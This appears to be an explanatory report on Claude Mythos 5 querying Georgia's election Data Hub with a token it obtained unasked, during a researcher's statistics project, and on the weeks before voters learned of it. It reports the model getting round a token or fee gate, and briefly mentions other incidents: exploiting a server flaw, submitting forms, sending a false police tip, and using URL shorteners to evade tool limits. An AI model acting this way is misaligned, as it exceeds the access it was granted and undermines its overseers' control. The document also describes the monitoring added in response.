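# The delay before voters learned that Claude had accessed Georgia election data

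## What Claude accessed in Georgia

Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, took voter statistics from a Georgia state website in a way nobody had asked it to. Critics object that neither Anthropic nor the state told Georgia's voters for weeks. Voters learned of it only on 25 October 2026, nine days before the midterm elections, when the press named Georgia.

How serious that delay was depends first on what Claude did and what data it took. Anthropic and the office of Georgia's Secretary of State, which oversees the state's elections, agree on most of this. Both say that Claude did not enter the system that holds individual voters' records and that it altered nothing. Their accounts of how Claude got to the data and what the data normally costs are harder to reconcile.

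### The task and the token

Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. They can answer questions, write code and, when connected to the internet, fetch data with little supervision. Anthropic says the model in this case was Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as one of two forms of the same model. The other form, Claude Fable 5, is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. This difference has no obvious bearing on a request for voter totals.

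*Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (Wickert and Groves, 2026), published in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reported that a researcher had assigned Mythos 5 a statistics project that required public data from a government agency's website. *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026), published by Axios, quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the model had then, without being asked, requested a token to query a dashboard holding "information normally available for a fee".

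An access token is a digital pass that lets a visitor's program request data from a website. A dashboard, which is a web page of charts and tables, usually gets its numbers from a database, and that database may accept only requests that include a valid token. Some sites issue a token to every browser that opens the page, without the reader noticing. Others issue one only to people who have registered or paid. Much of the later dispute over the word "paywall" depends on which of these Georgia's website did.

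In its 9 October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described several incidents without naming the organizations involved. EconoTimes' *Claude’s Georgia Data Hub Query Returned Aggregate Counts, Anthropic Says* (2026) adds a detail from that report. The model had found old instructions online for requesting a dashboard token, and it used the token to query the database without paying the usual fee.

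Anthropic did not name Georgia in that report, so readers had to match the passage to the state afterwards. Wickert and Groves wrote only that the company "appeared to reference" the Georgia incident. The passage closely matches what the spokesperson later said about Georgia, which also mentioned the statistics project, the token, the dashboard and the fee. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic identified the state in comments to Fox Business.

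Axios's headline phrase "without authorization" can mislead. Curi and Isenstadt's opening sentence described access "without human authorization", which matches the spokesperson's account that no person at Anthropic had told the model to request the token. Whether the state permitted the access is a separate question, and Georgia's officials say they permit it to everyone. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic thought training may encourage models to persist when something blocks a task, but that the company did not identify this as the cause of the Georgia query.

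Claude accessed the data during internal use "for a statistics project", according to the Anthropic spokesperson whom Curi and Isenstadt quoted. Automated news summaries have spread the error that this happened during training. AiSeek's *Claude accessed Georgia’s paid election data during training* (2026) makes this claim and attributes it to Anthropic. In a training run, developers adjust the model itself, often by having it attempt huge numbers of tasks that no person reads one by one, and the data involved can shape how the model later behaves. Here a researcher was using an existing model for a particular piece of work. Anthropic's statement gives no reason to think that Georgia's figures were used to train Claude.

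### Statistics, voter lists and the registration system

Several headlines used the term "voter data", which could mean any of three things that Georgia keeps, and the privacy stakes differ greatly between them.

The Data Hub is the Secretary of State's public website for election and voter statistics. WSB-TV's *AI bot accessed public voter data through Georgia data hub, state says* (2026) describes it as a place where the state makes information available "for people and systems to access", so a visit by a program is not in itself unusual. According to EconoTimes, the state's page for the hub presents it as an interactive resource and lists downloadable statistics on active and inactive voters.

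Anyone may also buy voter lists from the state, which are files with a row for each registered voter. The voter registration system is separate from both. Election officials use it to store and maintain individual voters' records.

| | What it holds | Who can normally get it | Whether Claude reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Hub | Statistics about voters and elections | Anyone, through the website | Yes |
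| Voter lists | A row for each registered voter | Anyone who pays the state's fee | No, according to Anthropic and the state |
| Voter registration system | The state's own records of individual voters | Election officials | No, according to Anthropic and the state |

The Anthropic spokesperson told Wickert and Groves that Claude obtained "only aggregate counts", which are totals for groups of voters with no record of any individual. In an invented precinct, a count might read "Precinct 12, active voters aged 18 to 29: 312", while an individual record might read "Dana Example, 40 Pine Street, active, last voted November 2024". Adding up individual records produces the count, but someone with only the count cannot recover Dana Example's record. Very small groups are an exception, since a count of one may point to a recognizable neighbour. Even such a count would add little to what a buyer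 can already learn, because Georgia sells records of individual voters.

Curi and Isenstadt called the data "aggregate vote counts", and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) also uses the phrase. These were most likely counts of voters, and almost certainly not the number of votes that each candidate received. The spokesperson said that anyone could derive the counts from the voter data that Georgia sells. Because ballots are secret, a list of voters can show how many people in a precinct are registered or turned out, but not how many chose a given candidate.

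State officials described the same limits. Deputy Secretary of State Jordan Fuchs told reporters that the data was public and that Claude "did not get into the voter registration system", and the office added that Claude had not accessed a voter file. Compton (2026), in *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*, reported these denials for Fox Business. The agreement between the state and Anthropic is some evidence, but their accounts are not fully independent. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said that his office had done its own due diligence, but when reporters asked him about the data, he also relied on what Anthropic had said in its report. Both organizations also had reason to want the incident to look small. The state's first statement did not specify which dataset Claude had queried, as WSB-TV noted, so outsiders could not repeat the query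 and compare the results.

WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access to sensitive* (2026) reported that Andy Green, an associate professor of cybersecurity at Kennesaw State University in Georgia, had looked into the Data Hub and the office's website and found no sign that sensitive information was accessible there. He told viewers that nobody had compromised their voting records or altered their votes. His partial check agreed with the investigations by the state and by Anthropic, which had found that Claude had no access to data such as Social Security numbers.

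An examination like Green's can show what a visitor is able to reach on a website, but only the logs of Anthropic and the state could show which queries Claude ran. The site might also have changed between the access, whose date officials had not given, and Green's examination in late October. However, Robert Sinners, a spokesperson for the Secretary of State's office, told Wickert and Groves that the office saw "zero reason" to change its public website, so Green probably examined much the same site that Claude had queried. Green's assessment is good evidence about voters' privacy, but it does not address whether Claude avoided a fee.

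### Whether Claude got past a paywall

Curi and Isenstadt wrote that the model "bypassed a paywall", attributing this to both Georgia officials and Anthropic. The Anthropic statement they quoted does not use the word "paywall". In it, the spokesperson acknowledged an unrequested token and information that normally costs money, which comes close to describing a paywall. Anthropic's earlier report, of 9 October, came closer. It listed a category of cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data "gated by a token or a fee", but that category could include free data, since a website can require a token without charging anybody.

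Georgia's officials rejected the word. Sinners said that Claude had accessed public information "just as anyone else in this country can" and that there had been no breach or hack. According to Tech Times UK, the office published a statement on 26 October that Anthropic had confirmed that its agent bypassed no paywall and used information available through the public Data Hub, which the office describes as free. The Axios article thus cites Georgia officials as a source for the bypass, which they denied a day later. Perhaps two officials understood the matter differently, or the reporters combined an official's confirmation of the access with Anthropic's remark about the fee.

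Anthropic's description of the fee changed over the same two days. In the statement that Axios published on 25 October, the spokesperson said the fee applied to the information in the dashboard. On 26 October, the spokesperson told Wickert and Groves that people could derive the counts from voter data that the state offers "to anyone for a fee". The later statement mentions a fee only for the underlying voter data, so the counts themselves could be free. This is closer to Georgia's position, whether or not Anthropic meant it as a correction.

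On that reading, both accounts can be true. Suppose a statistician wants the number of young voters in Precinct 12, which the Data Hub doesn't display on any page. The statistician would normally buy the voter list and count the rows. But suppose the database behind the dashboard will compute the figure for any program that presents a token, and the website gives a token to any program that requests one. Claude requests the token, sends the query and receives the total. Anthropic can then truthfully say that people normally pay for this information, and Georgia can truthfully say that anyone could have made the same request without being asked to pay.

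The accounts conflict only if the dashboard itself was for paying customers. In that case Claude avoided a charge, and Sinners's comparison with "anyone else" would be wrong. The detail about old instructions gives this possibility some support, because it suggests that Claude used a route the state no longer advertised. EconoTimes also says that the model queried the database without paying the usual fee. The evidence against it is the free downloads on the state's page, Anthropic's more careful wording of 26 October, and the office's claim that Anthropic had confirmed its version, though that confirmation would be stronger evidence if it came from Anthropic directly. To settle the dispute, someone would have to identify the dashboard and show on what terms the state issued tokens for it. A price list would not be enough, since everyone accepts that Georgia sells voter data and also publishes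 statistics for free.

"Paywall" is probably too strong a word, since no one has described a payment page or customer account that Claude got around. Georgia's phrase is too weak. Anyone could have requested the token, but that does not mean the state expected visitors to do so. Sinners's comparison also leaves out that the model obtained a credential on its own initiative, which is what made the incident worth reporting at Anthropic. Anthropic says it has since put measures in place to block such actions.

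Even on the reading least favourable to Anthropic, Georgia's loss was an unpaid fee for totals that anyone could have calculated from data on sale to the public. Voters told the same day would have had no registration to correct and no stolen personal information to guard against. The case for telling them sooner therefore depends on other reasons, such as their interest in knowing what AI systems do on election websites, or the damage to trust when such news arrives late.

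## The timeline from the access to the naming of Georgia

Georgia's Secretary of State's office knew about the access for 17 days before the press named the state on 25 October 2026. Anthropic knew for longer, probably between three and a half and five weeks. The full length of the delay remains unknown because neither has published the date when Claude queried the Data Hub.

The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the White House task force that receives AI companies' incident reports, gave the date of discovery in its statement of 9 October. Axios printed the statement in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The voting dates come from the State of Georgia's page *2026 Election* and from Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia 2026 election*, which also gives the absentee ballot calendar.

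| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Not public | Claude queries the Data Hub | Wickert and Groves, who note the missing date |
| June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5 | Wickert and Groves |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers a batch of incidents, almost certainly including Georgia's | SI Force, in Curi and colleagues |
| 5 October | Voter registration closes, and counties can start mailing absentee ballots | Fox 5 Atlanta |
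| 8 October | Anthropic notifies Georgia's Secretary of State's office | The office, in WSB-TV |
| 9 October | The White House also alerts the office | The office, in WSB-TV |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report without naming Georgia | Anthropic |
| 13 October | Early voting in person begins | *2026 Election* |
| 25 October | The press names Georgia | Compton; Curi and Isenstadt |
| 26 October | Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger and Anthropic confirm the access to Atlanta news outlets | WSB-TV; Wickert and Groves |
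| 27 October | Townhall, a conservative news site, publishes an article on the incident | Townhall |
| 30 October | Early voting ends | *2026 Election* |
| 3 November | Election Day | *2026 Election* |

### From the access to its discovery

Wickert and Groves noted on 26 October that the date of the access was missing, and none appears to have come out since. It is fairly safe to say that the access happened by late September, since Anthropic cannot have discovered the incident before it happened. The access could have come before the June release of Mythos 5, because AI companies run new models themselves before they release them.

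Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was among the models that got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests before deployment. Anthropic also uses unreleased or barely released models for everyday work. In a risk report, it wrote that its staff relied heavily on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for coding and other tasks when only certain customers could get it. A researcher could therefore have given Mythos 5 the statistics project in May or earlier.

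Other cases Anthropic reported at the same time show how long such an incident can go unnoticed. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's public form in August and one in May. If Anthropic discovered the May application with the rest of the batch, it had gone unnoticed for at least 16 weeks. A gap of months is plausible for Georgia too, but a gap of a few days is also possible.

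The length of the delay depends heavily on the missing date. If Claude queried the Data Hub on 15 June, voters learned of it 132 days later. If the query took place on 20 September, the delay was 35 days. Without the date, any claim about whether voters waited "months" is a guess.

As far as is publicly known, nobody had noticed the access during this period, so nobody could have told voters. Anthropic held a record of what Claude had done, and the state's web server may have logged the request. The researcher may have received the counts without asking how the model had obtained them. A long gap before anyone noticed would count against Anthropic's monitoring of its own models, but it would not show that anyone had chosen to withhold the information from voters.

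### From discovery to notification

The SI Force's statement refers to "various prior incidents" that Anthropic "discovered in late September" but does not mention Georgia. The Georgia case is very likely one of them, because the statement concerned the misuse of "government and other systems" and Anthropic's report, published the same day, included cases involving state agencies' websites. But Anthropic may not have found every case on a single day, and neither the company nor the state has given a separate discovery date for Georgia.

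Anthropic contacted Georgia on 8 October. If "late September" means the last ten days of the month, that was 8 to 17 days later, or roughly one to two weeks.

The date of 8 October comes from Georgia's office. EconoTimes noted that Anthropic's report did not say when the company had contacted each agency. The State Department official gave the date some independent support, telling Curi and colleagues that Anthropic had contacted the department on Thursday, also 8 October, so the company was apparently notifying several agencies that day. By 9 October Anthropic was saying publicly that it had notified all the agencies.

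Until then, as far as is known, only Anthropic had the information and could have published it. Some of this time has an innocent explanation, because a company that finds an odd entry in its logs has to work out which website the model visited, what it took and whether it did the same elsewhere. A week or two is not obviously too long to do that for a whole batch of cases, though Anthropic has not explained how it spent the time.

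### From notification to naming

The 17 days from 8 to 25 October are the part of the delay with the firmest dates. They are also the part when several parties knew and any of them could have spoken.

Georgia's office probably knew before the White House did. The SI Force said on 9 October that Anthropic had contacted it "earlier today", a day after Georgia's office heard from the company. The White House then alerted the office as well. Anthropic, the state and the White House all knew from that day, and none of them publicly named Georgia for another 16 days. Anthropic said it was withholding names partly because the affected organizations had asked it to. An unnamed source told Curi and Isenstadt that administration officials had urged the state to make the matter public sooner.

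Anthropic chose to leave names out of its report, but two other affected agencies had already become publicly known through their own officials by the evening of 9 October. The State Department official had described the visa applications to Axios, and police officials in Philadelphia had said that an Anthropic model sent them a false tip about a homicide.

Curi and Isenstadt wrote that Anthropic had notified Georgia and the White House "weeks ago". That is accurate, because Anthropic had notified Georgia 17 days earlier and the White House 16 days earlier, both more than two weeks. The word would mislead only a reader who took it to mean a month or more.

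If the 9 October report counts as the disclosure, only one day passed between the notice to Georgia and publication. Georgia voters could learn from the report what Claude had done, but not that the agency ran their state's elections.

It is harder to establish how long the state had a settled account of the facts. The office told WSB-TV that it had done its own investigation, but the station did not report when that ended. The office would have had a clear answer for two weeks if it finished on 10 October, but for only a day if it finished on 24 October.

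Early in-person voting opened on 13 October, after the first five of these 17 days, and continued through the other twelve. Georgians cast more than 188,600 ballots on the first day, a record for a midterm, according to CBS News' *Georgia early voting opens with record first-day midterm turnout*. By 23 October they had cast 1,632,973 early ballots, or 19.9% of registered voters, according to Civic Forge Solutions' *The Metro Atlanta Core and Atlanta suburban counties are gaining share* (2026). Civic Forge Solutions is a data firm that works for Democrats, but its count is consistent with the state's own figures. The Secretary of State's office put early in-person voting above 2 million by 28 October, according to CBS News' *Georgia breaks early voting record*.

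So at least 1.6 million people had voted before they could have known that the incident involved Georgia. The number by 25 October was higher, because *2026 Election* lists the Saturday in between as a compulsory voting day.

Even a prompt announcement on 8 October would have come too late for some people. Voter registration had been closed for three days, and some counties may already have posted absentee ballots. But the announcement would have come before early in-person voting began and two weeks before the 23 October deadline to request an absentee ballot.

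Anthropic was publicly discussing the election in the meantime. On 14 October, the day after early voting opened, it said it planned to add official voting information for each state to Claude, according to EconoTimes.

### Which outlet named Georgia first

Fox Business was probably the first to name Georgia. Compton's article was created at 5:32 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 25 October, according to its metadata, and the Axios article by Curi and Isenstadt has a publication time of 6:26 p.m. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic identified the state in comments to Fox Business, which is consistent with this order.

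A creation time can record when an editor opened a draft, before any reader could see it, and Fox Business changed its page as late as 8 p.m. Such time stamps are also not always reliable to the hour. For example, the page of Anthropic's report has a publication time just after noon Eastern on 9 October, but Curi and colleagues wrote that the report came out "late Friday".

The other reason is that the Atlanta station WSB-TV may have reported the story before both national outlets. EconoTimes cited a WSB-TV report on the incident in an article stamped 8:16 p.m. that Sunday, so the station had the story by then, but the hour of its first report is unclear.

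Georgians learned of the incident from journalists on a Sunday evening, 17 days after their state government did. An hour's difference in publication time did not matter to voters. The order of publication also cannot show who first told the press, because the early articles drew on both Anthropic and Georgia officials.

### From naming to the election

Georgia was named nine days before Election Day, 3 November. By then anyone could publish the information, and the main work left was to confirm and correct it.

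The mistaken claim that the access happened during training probably began with the first version of the Axios article, which placed it "in a training run". By 10:13 p.m. Curi and Isenstadt had changed this to "an internal statistics project", but some automated summaries kept the error.

On Monday 26 October Raffensperger confirmed the access and told Georgians that "elections are secure, go out and vote", as WSB-TV reported. The story also spread beyond Georgia that day, when Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) ran on the website of a San Diego station.

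In a follow-up on the same Monday, the Guardian reported Anthropic as saying that an old version of the agency's website had issued such access tokens to visitors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026). This supports Georgia's claim that anyone could have obtained the data in the same way. It does not help to date the access, since an old version of a website can stay reachable for years after it is replaced.

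About four in five registered voters had not voted by 23 October and still had time to weigh the news. Early voting continued for five more weekdays, through 30 October. Those who had already voted could not take their ballots back.

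## What Anthropic published, and why it did not name Georgia

On 9 October, 16 days before the press named Georgia, Anthropic published an account of what Claude had done. Whether the company told the public promptly depends largely on whether an account that omits the state's name counts as disclosure. It does for people who study how AI models behave, because they could learn nearly everything they needed from it. But Georgia's voters could not tell that the account concerned them, because it did not name their state.

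Anthropic said it did not name the affected organizations because doing so could expose vulnerabilities in their systems and because the organizations had asked not to be named. The concern about vulnerabilities was reasonable on 9 October but probably does not justify 16 days of silence about Georgia. A request from Georgia would be a better reason, but no source found so far shows whether it made one.

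### What readers could learn from the 9 October report

Anthropic presented the report as part of an effort to write more often about how its models behave. It already releases each new model with a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. If Anthropic had held the case for one of those documents, it might not have come out until after the election. The separate report was faster, and Anthropic published it only a day after contacting Georgia's office.

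The report covers four kinds of behavior. In the first, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In the second, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. This group probably includes the visa applications and the false tip to Philadelphia police. In the third, Claude used URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. In the fourth, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The passage that matches the Georgia case belongs to this last group.

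The old instructions Claude followed were on a state agency's archived web page, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Officials Urged Georgia to Disclose Claude Data Query Sooner, Axios Reports* (2026). This fits the Guardian's account of where the token came from, because an archived page is a saved copy of an earlier version.

A Georgian who read the report on 10 October, three days before early in-person voting opened, could have learned that Claude had obtained data from an agency's website without paying the usual fee, that nobody had told it to, and that Anthropic thought the harm was small. Anthropic did not state in the report that the agency was in Georgia or that it ran elections. It did write that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, but that description was too broad to identify the state.

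People who relied on news coverage had even less information. Engadget's headline on 10 October, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026), could have referred to any government. Because Anthropic had not named Georgia, reporters could not call the state's officials to ask what had happened, as they could with the State Department and the Philadelphia police.

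Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It considered them much less severe than the incidents in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. That is a fair comparison for Georgia, where Claude took totals that anyone could have worked out from data that was for sale. But Anthropic was ranking the cases by what they implied for alignment and security, not by how much the people of a state would want to know about an AI model's activity on their election office's website weeks before a vote.

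The missing names also made it hard to check Anthropic's judgment that no sensitive data was involved, because outsiders could not inspect the website or ask the agency whether it agreed. After Georgia was publicly identified, state officials and a cybersecurity academic who looked at the site both supported that judgment.

Anthropic wrote, accurately, that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It gave no dates for these contacts, so readers could easily have assumed that officials had known for weeks, when Georgia's office had known for a day.

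### Whether the passage describes Georgia

The link between the report and Georgia comes mainly from the press. The spokesperson's published statements of 25 and 26 October match the passage but do not mention the report.

Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger came closer to confirming the link when WSB-TV quoted him citing what Anthropic had said "in their report". He may have meant the published report or a private one the company sent his office. Either way, the two incidents are so alike that they are very likely the same one.

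Anthropic could remove the remaining doubt by stating in one sentence which agency the passage concerned, and it has a reason to do so. If it was some other agency, the company would have published nothing about the Georgia case before 25 October and would lose its best defense against the charge of delay.

### Protecting vulnerabilities

Anthropic's worry about exposing vulnerabilities comes from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-standing practice in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in an organization's software first reports it privately, so that the organization has time to fix it before the details reach attackers. The finder publishes those details once the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed. The deadline keeps the organization from ignoring the problem indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days.

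By this standard, Anthropic had good reason not to name Georgia on 9 October. The state's office had known for only a day, which is very little time to examine a database and decide whether its token system needed repair. Anthropic was also describing the method publicly, and a reader who knew both the method and the state could have looked for the same archived page and tried to repeat the query.

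The security reason for not naming Georgia weakened over the following two weeks. Robert Sinners, the spokesperson for the Secretary of State's office, told Wickert and Groves that the office saw no reason to change its public website. If he was right, there was no flaw, and withholding Georgia's name served no security purpose once the office had reached that conclusion. If he was wrong, the flaw was probably still open when Anthropic discussed the case with the press on 25 October. Either way, the company did not keep the name private until a repair was complete.

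One way around this dilemma is that the state could have closed the old token route on its servers without changing any page that visitors see, which would leave Sinners's statement literally true. That seems unlikely, because an office that had just repaired a leak in its fee system would have had trouble insisting that Claude had not bypassed a paywall.

Anthropic applied the rule to every case, though it fits some much better than it fits Georgia. If an organization's server runs commands for strangers, naming the organization early could lead to real damage. A single rule is also simpler to apply than separate decisions about each organization. But Anthropic already knew that the cases differed, since it had sorted them into categories.

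Coordinated disclosure does not always require keeping secret who has the flaw. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, about a week after each private report, which company and product the report concerned and when the deadline would expire. It still held back the technical details, which an attacker needs. Once Georgia had had a few days to investigate, Anthropic could similarly have added that the website belonged to Georgia's Secretary of State and removed the explanation of how Claude got the token.

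Such a notice would have carried some risk, because curious people might have started testing Georgia's election websites in the month before a vote, when the staff who had to deal with them were already busy. Still, anyone who wants to interfere with a Georgia election already knows that these websites exist. Voters could have learned what concerned them from a short notice that left out the method, and an attacker would have learned very little from it.

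### The organizations' requests

Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the names of the organizations in its examples "at their request". This wording suggests that all of them had asked, but a company summarizing several cases might write the same if only some had. Georgia's office could have asked, since it heard from Anthropic on 8 October, about a day before the report came out.

If Georgia did ask, much of the responsibility for the 16-day delay lies with the state rather than Anthropic. Companies that report a problem to a public agency usually let the agency decide how to tell the public. This is practical because election officials know which rumors are circulating and which voters might stay home if they hear that an AI model has been "in" the state's data. Overriding those officials could also make other agencies less willing to cooperate with the company.

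Deferring to a request for anonymity is harder to justify when it comes from an election office than from a business. A business is mostly protecting its own reputation, while an election office works for the voters who would be kept uninformed, and its head is an elected politician. Anthropic also had its own interest in keeping Georgia anonymous, because its model had caused the incident and a report about an unnamed agency was less likely to become an election story. This does not show that Anthropic acted in bad faith, but it is a reason to want to know what each side asked for.

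If Georgia did not ask Anthropic to leave it out, the worry about vulnerabilities is the only remaining explanation. Either the company or the state could settle this by saying whether Georgia made such a request and when.

Any request no longer mattered by the evening of 25 October. WSB-TV published its first article on the incident at 4:12 p.m. Eastern, according to the page, and attributed it to the Secretary of State's office. That is 80 minutes before the creation time of the Fox Business article, so WSB-TV was probably the first to name Georgia. The timing also suggests that the state had already spoken when Anthropic confirmed the case in the national press. If so, the company was not breaking a confidence.

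In statements to Curi and Isenstadt on 25 October and to Wickert and Groves the next day, the spokesperson addressed what the model did, but not when it happened or why the public had waited to learn that the state was Georgia.

### The safeguards Anthropic added

The spokesperson said on 25 October that Anthropic had since put in place "mitigations to block these kinds of actions". The company had been tightening its controls before it found the Georgia case. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it wrote that it had extended its offline monitoring, in which software reviews the record of a model's actions afterwards, to most of its staff's work with AI agents. This monitoring can find a query like the one in Georgia but cannot stop it.

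The October measure that drew the most attention was a ban on live web access for Anthropic's internal evaluations, which Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic planned to keep the ban until it was confident that it could monitor and control its agents, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

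This ban would probably not have prevented the Georgia query, because the researcher was using Claude for a piece of work, not testing it in an evaluation. EconoTimes also described two changes that are more relevant. Anthropic tightened the guardrails on some of the tools its models use to reach the internet, and it added monitoring. When Anthropic tested the monitoring on the cases in its report, the monitoring stopped the behavior each time. That is encouraging, but developers can fit a monitor to cases they already know, so a workaround that nobody at Anthropic has seen before would be a harder test.

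These measures also do not explain the delay in naming Georgia. Anthropic could restrict its own model without waiting for the state to act, and naming the state to voters would not have made the model harder to control.

### Which parts of the delay Anthropic has explained

| Interval | Length | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to discovery | Unknown | Partial: it found the cases during a review that began in July, but the date of the query is not public |
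| Discovery to notification | 8 to 17 days | None in the spokesperson's statements of 25 and 26 October |
| Notification to the 9 October report | 1 day | Hardly needed |
| The report to the naming of Georgia | 16 days | Vulnerabilities and the organizations' requests |

Сизов reports that the review began in July. This is consistent with the White House task force's statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, because a large review can take months to reach a particular record. By 9 September, Anthropic had run a first automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what its models did) and had used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic was looking for break-ins at least as serious as the four it already knew about, so a request for voter totals could have gone unnoticed.

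The most important gap in Anthropic's account is the time between discovery and notification. Neither of its reasons for withholding names explains that delay. A private notice to Georgia would not have exposed any vulnerability to the public, and Georgia could not have asked for anything before it knew about the incident. In coordinated disclosure, the private report should come quickly because the organization cannot start a repair until it knows about the problem.

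Anthropic may have spent the time checking what Claude had taken, though WSB-TV's 26 October account said an investigation by Anthropic followed the one by the state's office, which suggests that the company made contact before finishing its inquiries. It contacted the State Department on the same day as Georgia, so it may instead have prepared all the notices together. In that case, the fairly simple case of Georgia's voter totals may have waited while staff worked through more complicated ones.

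Anthropic had moved faster in the summer. According to its 30 July account of those incidents, it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, found signs of trouble that day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. There were fewer incidents in that batch, and their greater seriousness justified more urgency. The October cases involved several government agencies, so a somewhat longer wait is understandable.

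A few days mattered more than usual because of the election calendar. If Anthropic had told Georgia on 1 October, the state would have had 12 days instead of five before early in-person voting opened.

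## Why Georgia did not announce it, and the White House request

Georgia's Secretary of State's office could itself have told voters about the access from 8 October. One unnamed source says that administration officials urged it to do so and that it did not. The office's public position is that Claude took public information and did not break into anything. That is largely right and answers fears about privacy well, but it is a weaker reason for 17 days of silence, because the office could have told voters early that the incident was harmless.

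### The reported request

The claim about the White House comes from Curi and Isenstadt, whose source added that the requests "went unheeded". Tech Times UK repeated the claim two days later but credited Axios, so its article is not a second source. Neither the White House nor the office is known to have confirmed or denied the claim on the record.

WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access* (2026) reported that the office acknowledges the White House's alert of 9 October, so the two were in contact by then. The claim that anyone at the White House asked for an announcement has no independent support. Both sides might be describing the same phone call, with the office calling it an alert and the source calling it a request, but the source spoke of "requests", which suggests more than one conversation.

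Curi and Isenstadt gave no dates for the requests, so it is unclear how long the office waited after being asked. If an official asked on 9 October, the office let 16 days pass, including the start of early in-person voting. If the request came on 23 October, the office took two days, and it may already have been preparing the statement it gave to WSB-TV on 25 October. It is also unclear whether the office volunteered that statement or a reporter asked for it.

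The source may have had a motive. Curi and Isenstadt ended their article by noting that the administration had earlier faulted Anthropic for inadequate disclosure and that it was now "Georgia's turn". Someone in the administration would benefit from a story in which the White House had pushed for openness, and someone at Anthropic would benefit if the blame moved to the state. But the office had good reason to deny a false claim. Its statement of 26 October disputed the paywall claim in the same Axios article, yet Tech Times UK's account of the statement mentions no denial of the White House request. This is weak evidence that the White House made some request, but it does not show that the office refused a clear and early one.

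The White House could also have named Georgia. It may have left the decision to the state because states run their own elections. But even if administration officials thought voters ought to know, they kept the information private for as long as the office did.

### The office's reasons

No official appears to have explained publicly why the office waited. Its representatives mostly addressed whether anyone had broken in instead. Fuchs, the deputy secretary, stressed that the data was public. Sinners, the spokesperson, told Wickert and Groves that there had been no "unlawful or harmful tampering" with voter information or election systems. According to Tech Times UK, Raffensperger said that "accessing public information is not a hack" and called it "reckless and dangerous" to pretend otherwise.

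Raffensperger came closest to giving a reason for not announcing the access when he told WSB-TV that some people thought "there's nothing there, because it was publicly available". He did not say who they were, but they may have been his own staff.

These remarks suggest an argument with four premises:

1. The information was public.
2. Nobody breached a system.
3. The office's own inquiry found that Claude had no access to sensitive information.
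4. An election office needs to announce an incident only if it harms voters or election systems.

If all four premises were true, there would have been nothing to announce. Officials openly stated the first three but not the fourth, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

There is good evidence that the information was public. Six months earlier, the Georgia Secretary of State's news release *Secretary Raffensperger Unveils New Voter Data Tool to Enhance Election Transparency* (2026) promoted the Data Hub and announced that Georgians could now view turnout by party. Claude's counts included turnout in previous elections, the sort of figure the hub exists to provide, according to *Georgia election officials confirm AI bot accessed public voting data* (2026), an article from the Atlanta radio station 95.5 WSB. A fee would not make the totals any more private, though whether Claude should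 have paid for the information is in dispute.

Public data can still compromise privacy, however, so someone has to check what it reveals. In August The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that someone could combine Georgia's public voting data to work out, with high confidence, how some early in-person voters had voted. State officials had known about the problem since 2022 but had not updated the software. The method requires detailed data from several sources, and nobody has suggested that the totals Claude accessed would have been enough. In this case the office, Anthropic and an outside academic all found nothing sensitive.

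The claim that this was not a hack also has some legal support. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the main US anti-hacking law probably does not bar people from collecting data from a public website, even against the owner's wishes. *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn’t a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares* (Crocker, 2022), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes the ruling. Georgia is in a different circuit, so the ruling does not bind courts there. The ruling also concerned pages that anyone could open without logging in, so it would apply less clearly if Georgia had meant to issue tokens only to certain visitors.

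The office has not published its inquiry, but the finding is probably correct because the office could check its own server's logs. An unfinished inquiry would have been a good reason to wait several days, since an early but wrong statement would have been worse than a late one. That is the office's best defence, but no official seems to have offered it.

### Whether a harmless incident needs an announcement

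One practical reason to announce only harmful incidents is that programs visit public websites constantly. Search engines copy pages, researchers download tables and AI companies collect text. If a state office announced every visit, voters would soon stop reading the notices and miss the few that mattered.

The office could have seen at the time that the Claude query was different from that traffic, because ordinary visits to a statistics page do not lead to alerts from an AI company and the White House. In April, the office had also put out a news release about a new way to view turnout figures, so it did not reserve announcements for emergencies. A short notice about an AI agent on the same website would have taken little effort.

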